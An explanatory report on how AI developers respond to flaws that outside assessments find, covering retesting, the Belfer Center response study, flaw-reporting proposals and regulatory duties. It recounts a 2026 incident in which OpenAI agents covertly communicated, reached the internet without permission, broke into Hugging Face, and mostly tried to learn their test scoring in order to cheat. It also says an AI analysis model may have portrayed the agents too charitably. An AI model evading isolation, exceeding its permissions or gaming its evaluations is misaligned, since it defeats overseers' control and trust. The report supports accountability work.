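After an assessment finds a flaw, someone at the company has to decide how serious it is, repair it and check that the repair works. Customers, other developers or the public may also need to know about it, and someone needs the power to act if the company does nothing. The process can stall at any of these steps, even when the company's own staff found the flaw.

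### From report to repair

OpenAI's staff had an early warning before its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating.

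The security team blocked the route it knew about, rebuilt the affected software, and let testing resume, but the agents were still inclined to look for other faults. By 8 July, they had found new ways to communicate and get online, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

A retest has to cover more than the original fault. Suppose an attack gets past a model's safeguards in 20% of attempts, and the company reports a fix. If nothing had changed, 14 attempts in a row would all fail only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). Fourteen straight failures are therefore good evidence that the attack has become less effective, but poor evidence about a reworded version, especially if the company trained the model on the wording in the report. The retest should include new attacks and preferably be done by people outside the team that made the repair.

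Who can make a company take each step depends largely on who found the problem.

| Step | Company's own staff | Contracted assessor | Independent researcher | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the company | Management can require it | The contract can require it | The researcher decides | A law or testing agreement can require it |
| Response | Management or the board can require it | The contract can require it | The company decides | A regulator may be able to demand it |
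| Repair | Management or the board can order it | The company decides, unless the contract says otherwise | The company decides | A regulator may be able to order it |
| Retest | Management or the board can order it | The company has to grant access again | The researcher can test the public version | A regulator may be able to demand access |
| Disclosure | The company decides, unless a law requires it | The contract settles who decides | The researcher decides | The body decides, within confidentiality rules |
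| Consequences if the company does nothing | The board can replace managers | The assessor can leave, or go public if the contract allows | The researcher can publish or complain to a regulator | A regulator may be able to impose a fine or restrict the model |

Only a regulator with the legal power to do so can force a company to fix a problem it doesn't want to fix. The UK AI Security Institute has no such power. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute's tests as a way to encourage companies' best efforts, and the science as too young to certify that a model is safe.

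Companies have made some promises about how they will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' safety frameworks, found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that some frameworks did not make clear who has the authority to decide. At such a company, staff could establish that a model had crossed a threshold, but no one would be clearly responsible for stopping the release.

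Publicity can sometimes get a problem fixed when the assessor has no formal power, as it did after the Gender Shades audit. That audit produced simple numbers that anyone could compare between companies. It is harder to produce such numbers for a model's tendency to deceive its developers.

### How often companies respond in public

On 18 November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which counts companies' responses to such evaluations. Casper, Singh and two co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, then narrowed them down.

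| Group | Findings | What put a finding in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | It was a distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings that the researchers could track | 211 | It was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might show a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks |
| Significant risk | 179 | It also met risk criteria that the researchers had set in advance |
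| No adequate public response | 154 | The company had not documented a specific and proportionate response |

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. By this rule, companies had not responded to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%).

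The researchers also looked for responses from policymakers and found them for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action. Few governments could have taken binding action for most of the period, since California's SB 53 and the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect only in 2026.

The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* claims that, as far as its author knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to act. The Belfer Center figures give this some support, although the 25 documented responses suggest that companies sometimes act without being forced. The post also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof from AI companies to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous, when developers should have to show that it is safe. Outsiders who meet that burden still achieve little if the company can ignore their finding.

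Several features of the study affect how to read the 86%. It used developers' own frameworks to identify hazards, which makes it hard for companies to dismiss the findings as irrelevant but may leave out harms the frameworks don't cover, such as discrimination. The 154 cases can include inadequate responses as well as silence, and deciding whether a response is proportionate takes judgement. The findings also overlap somewhat, since reports averaged about 2.5 findings each and one repair might deal with several. Companies had only about three months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

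Some findings may not have called for a new response. If an outside team had confirmed that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known weapon, Anthropic could reasonably have left its safeguards unchanged, because it had already chosen them on that assumption.

### Whether companies make repairs quietly

A company may also have fixed a problem without saying so. The number of documented responses depends both on how many problems companies repair and on how often they describe a repair and credit the evaluator:

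share of findings repaired = 14% ÷ share of repairs that companies document and attribute

| Share of repairs that companies document and attribute | Share of significant findings repaired |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 14% | 100% |

So if every documented mitigation worked, companies may have fixed anywhere from 14% to 100% of the problems. Companies have some reasons not to disclose their fixes. A detailed description of a new safeguard can help attackers get around it, and an admission that the old one failed could be cited in a lawsuit. A safety team may also address dozens of problems in one update without disclosing which report prompted which change.

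On the other hand, companies like to advertise safety improvements, and they already publish long technical documents where they could mention fixes. It would be surprising if they had fixed nearly all the significant problems and taken credit for so few. The true share is probably well above 14%, but we can't tell from the study how far above.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, had the same difficulty. It relied on public documents, which it says probably led it to underestimate what companies do. It also warns that a company that acknowledges a risk has not necessarily reduced it. The 25 documented responses need similar caution, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

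The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a problem even if companies are making many repairs, because a hospital that uses a model, for example, cannot tell from the public record whether a flaw reported last year is still there.

*Unmitigated?* suggests interviews, incident reports and enforcement actions as better evidence of what companies do. For the 154 findings, the companies' own records of when they received each report, what they decided and why, and what they changed would be the most useful evidence. An embedded evaluator could examine these records for a random sample of the findings. A sample of 50 would be enough to estimate the share that were repaired with a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points.

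The original evaluators could also say whether the company replied, and could rerun their tests on current models to see whether the flaw remains and whether users are safer. If the flaw is gone, the company may have fixed it because of the report or may simply have replaced the model. Only the company's records could show whether the evaluation was the reason.

### Better ways to report a flaw

Independent researchers often have trouble even reporting a flaw. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Many companies offer only an email address for reports. They summarise proposals from a 2025 paper with 34 authors, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

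The paper proposes a standard flaw report. A researcher would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and add tags that help the company decide what to fix first. If the flaw concerns the model's answers, the researcher should also report how often the bad answer appears, because the company needs this figure to judge whether a repair has worked.

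Companies would set up programmes to receive these reports. Researchers could submit them anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduced and repaired the flaw. Companies would publish rules for testers and offer a safe harbour to those who followed them. They would also pay rewards for a wider range of flaws, because existing schemes often cover only security flaws.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report of a flaw to everyone the flaw affects. An attack on one model often works on similar models, and the center would save the researcher from working out whom to warn. However, telling more companies about an unrepaired flaw increases the chance of a leak, so the center would need good security and rules about whom to tell first.

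*FLARE-AI* (2026), a later work on flaw reporting, argues that policy discussions concentrate on tests that companies and their contractors run before release, and overlook independent researchers. There are far more potential testers outside a company than inside it, and those outside can react quickly when a new problem appears.

These proposals would make it easier to report a flaw, but a company could still ignore the report. In software security, a researcher can put pressure on a company by setting a date to publish the flaw. This works less well for a method of getting weapons instructions from a model, because publishing it could do serious harm and the company knows that a responsible researcher will hesitate. The centre could apply some pressure without revealing the flaw by publishing how many reports each company received, how many it answered and how long its answers took. Those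 figures would also fill much of the gap in the Belfer Center's data.

### Duties to respond, repair and retest

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently if formal mechanisms modelled on those sectors covered access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

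The law can require a response to an investigator's findings even if the investigator can't order repairs. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must by law respond in writing within 90 days to each one the board sends, and give reasons for any refusal. An AI law could similarly require a developer to accept, dispute or reject every significant finding by a deadline, and to give a date for any repair it promises.

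A government could justify requiring a company to answer a finding in writing even when the evidence is tentative, because the burden on the company would be small. The answer would help an authority decide whether to investigate further. An order to fix the problem needs stronger evidence, because the assessor may be wrong and a new safeguard may block legitimate work.

Someone also has to check that the problem was fixed. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration can give a company a written list of the problems they observed, and the agency can inspect again to see whether the company has corrected them. For AI, the original assessor could keep its access until it had completed a retest. Otherwise, the company can end the assessment after a bad result without the assessor ever learning whether the problem was fixed.

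*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to both the company and an oversight body, which could then hold the company to its corrective action. The public would get a statement of assurance. The paper notes that businesses using AI tools built by others rarely have the information they need from the developer to evaluate those tools in their own work. They would also struggle to check a repair, so they would depend on the statement of assurance.

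These formal duties do not guarantee compliance. For example, Southwest Airlines kept flying several aircraft after its regulator knew their inspections were overdue. The comparison with other industries shows which steps AI oversight lacks, but it is weaker evidence about how well those steps would work.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and published their report on 26 August.

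| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Questions | Seven about the models and their behaviour, including one that OpenAI added |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
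| Outside the scope | The effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score their test so they could cheat. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

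The investigation's scope left out much of what OpenAI's staff had done. The investigators could not examine why the warning in late May had so little effect, or what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. Their questions were about the agents, but somebody deciding whether to trust OpenAI would also want to know how the company had handled the warning.

Within the scope, METR checked whether the files it received were complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This made it unlikely that OpenAI had left out a large group of agents, whether deliberately or by mistake.

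But there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and sometimes describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

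METR's investigators also acknowledged a conflict of interest. They knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and wrote that this had affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would reduce this pressure, because investigators would no longer depend on companies to invite them.

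After the incident, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, two days after its monitoring raised an alert. It also isolated the main model's weights, delayed some of its most advanced training runs, restricted internet access in tests and put more computing power into monitoring. OpenAI attributed these changes mostly to the incident and its own investigation, so someone counting responses to outside evaluators could easily miss them.

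It is harder to tell whether the repairs worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and help identify improvements. Those advisers worked for OpenAI, while METR had not seen the report before publication and had no mandate to check OpenAI's claims or repairs. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

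According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents clearly violate people's intentions. The most serious incidents would be investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. A company that rated its own incidents could avoid an investigation by giving an embarrassing one a low rating, so it would be safer to let an outside body choose which logged incidents to investigate.

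On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. OpenAI could use a later phase to have one of the assessors test the repairs it made after the break-in.
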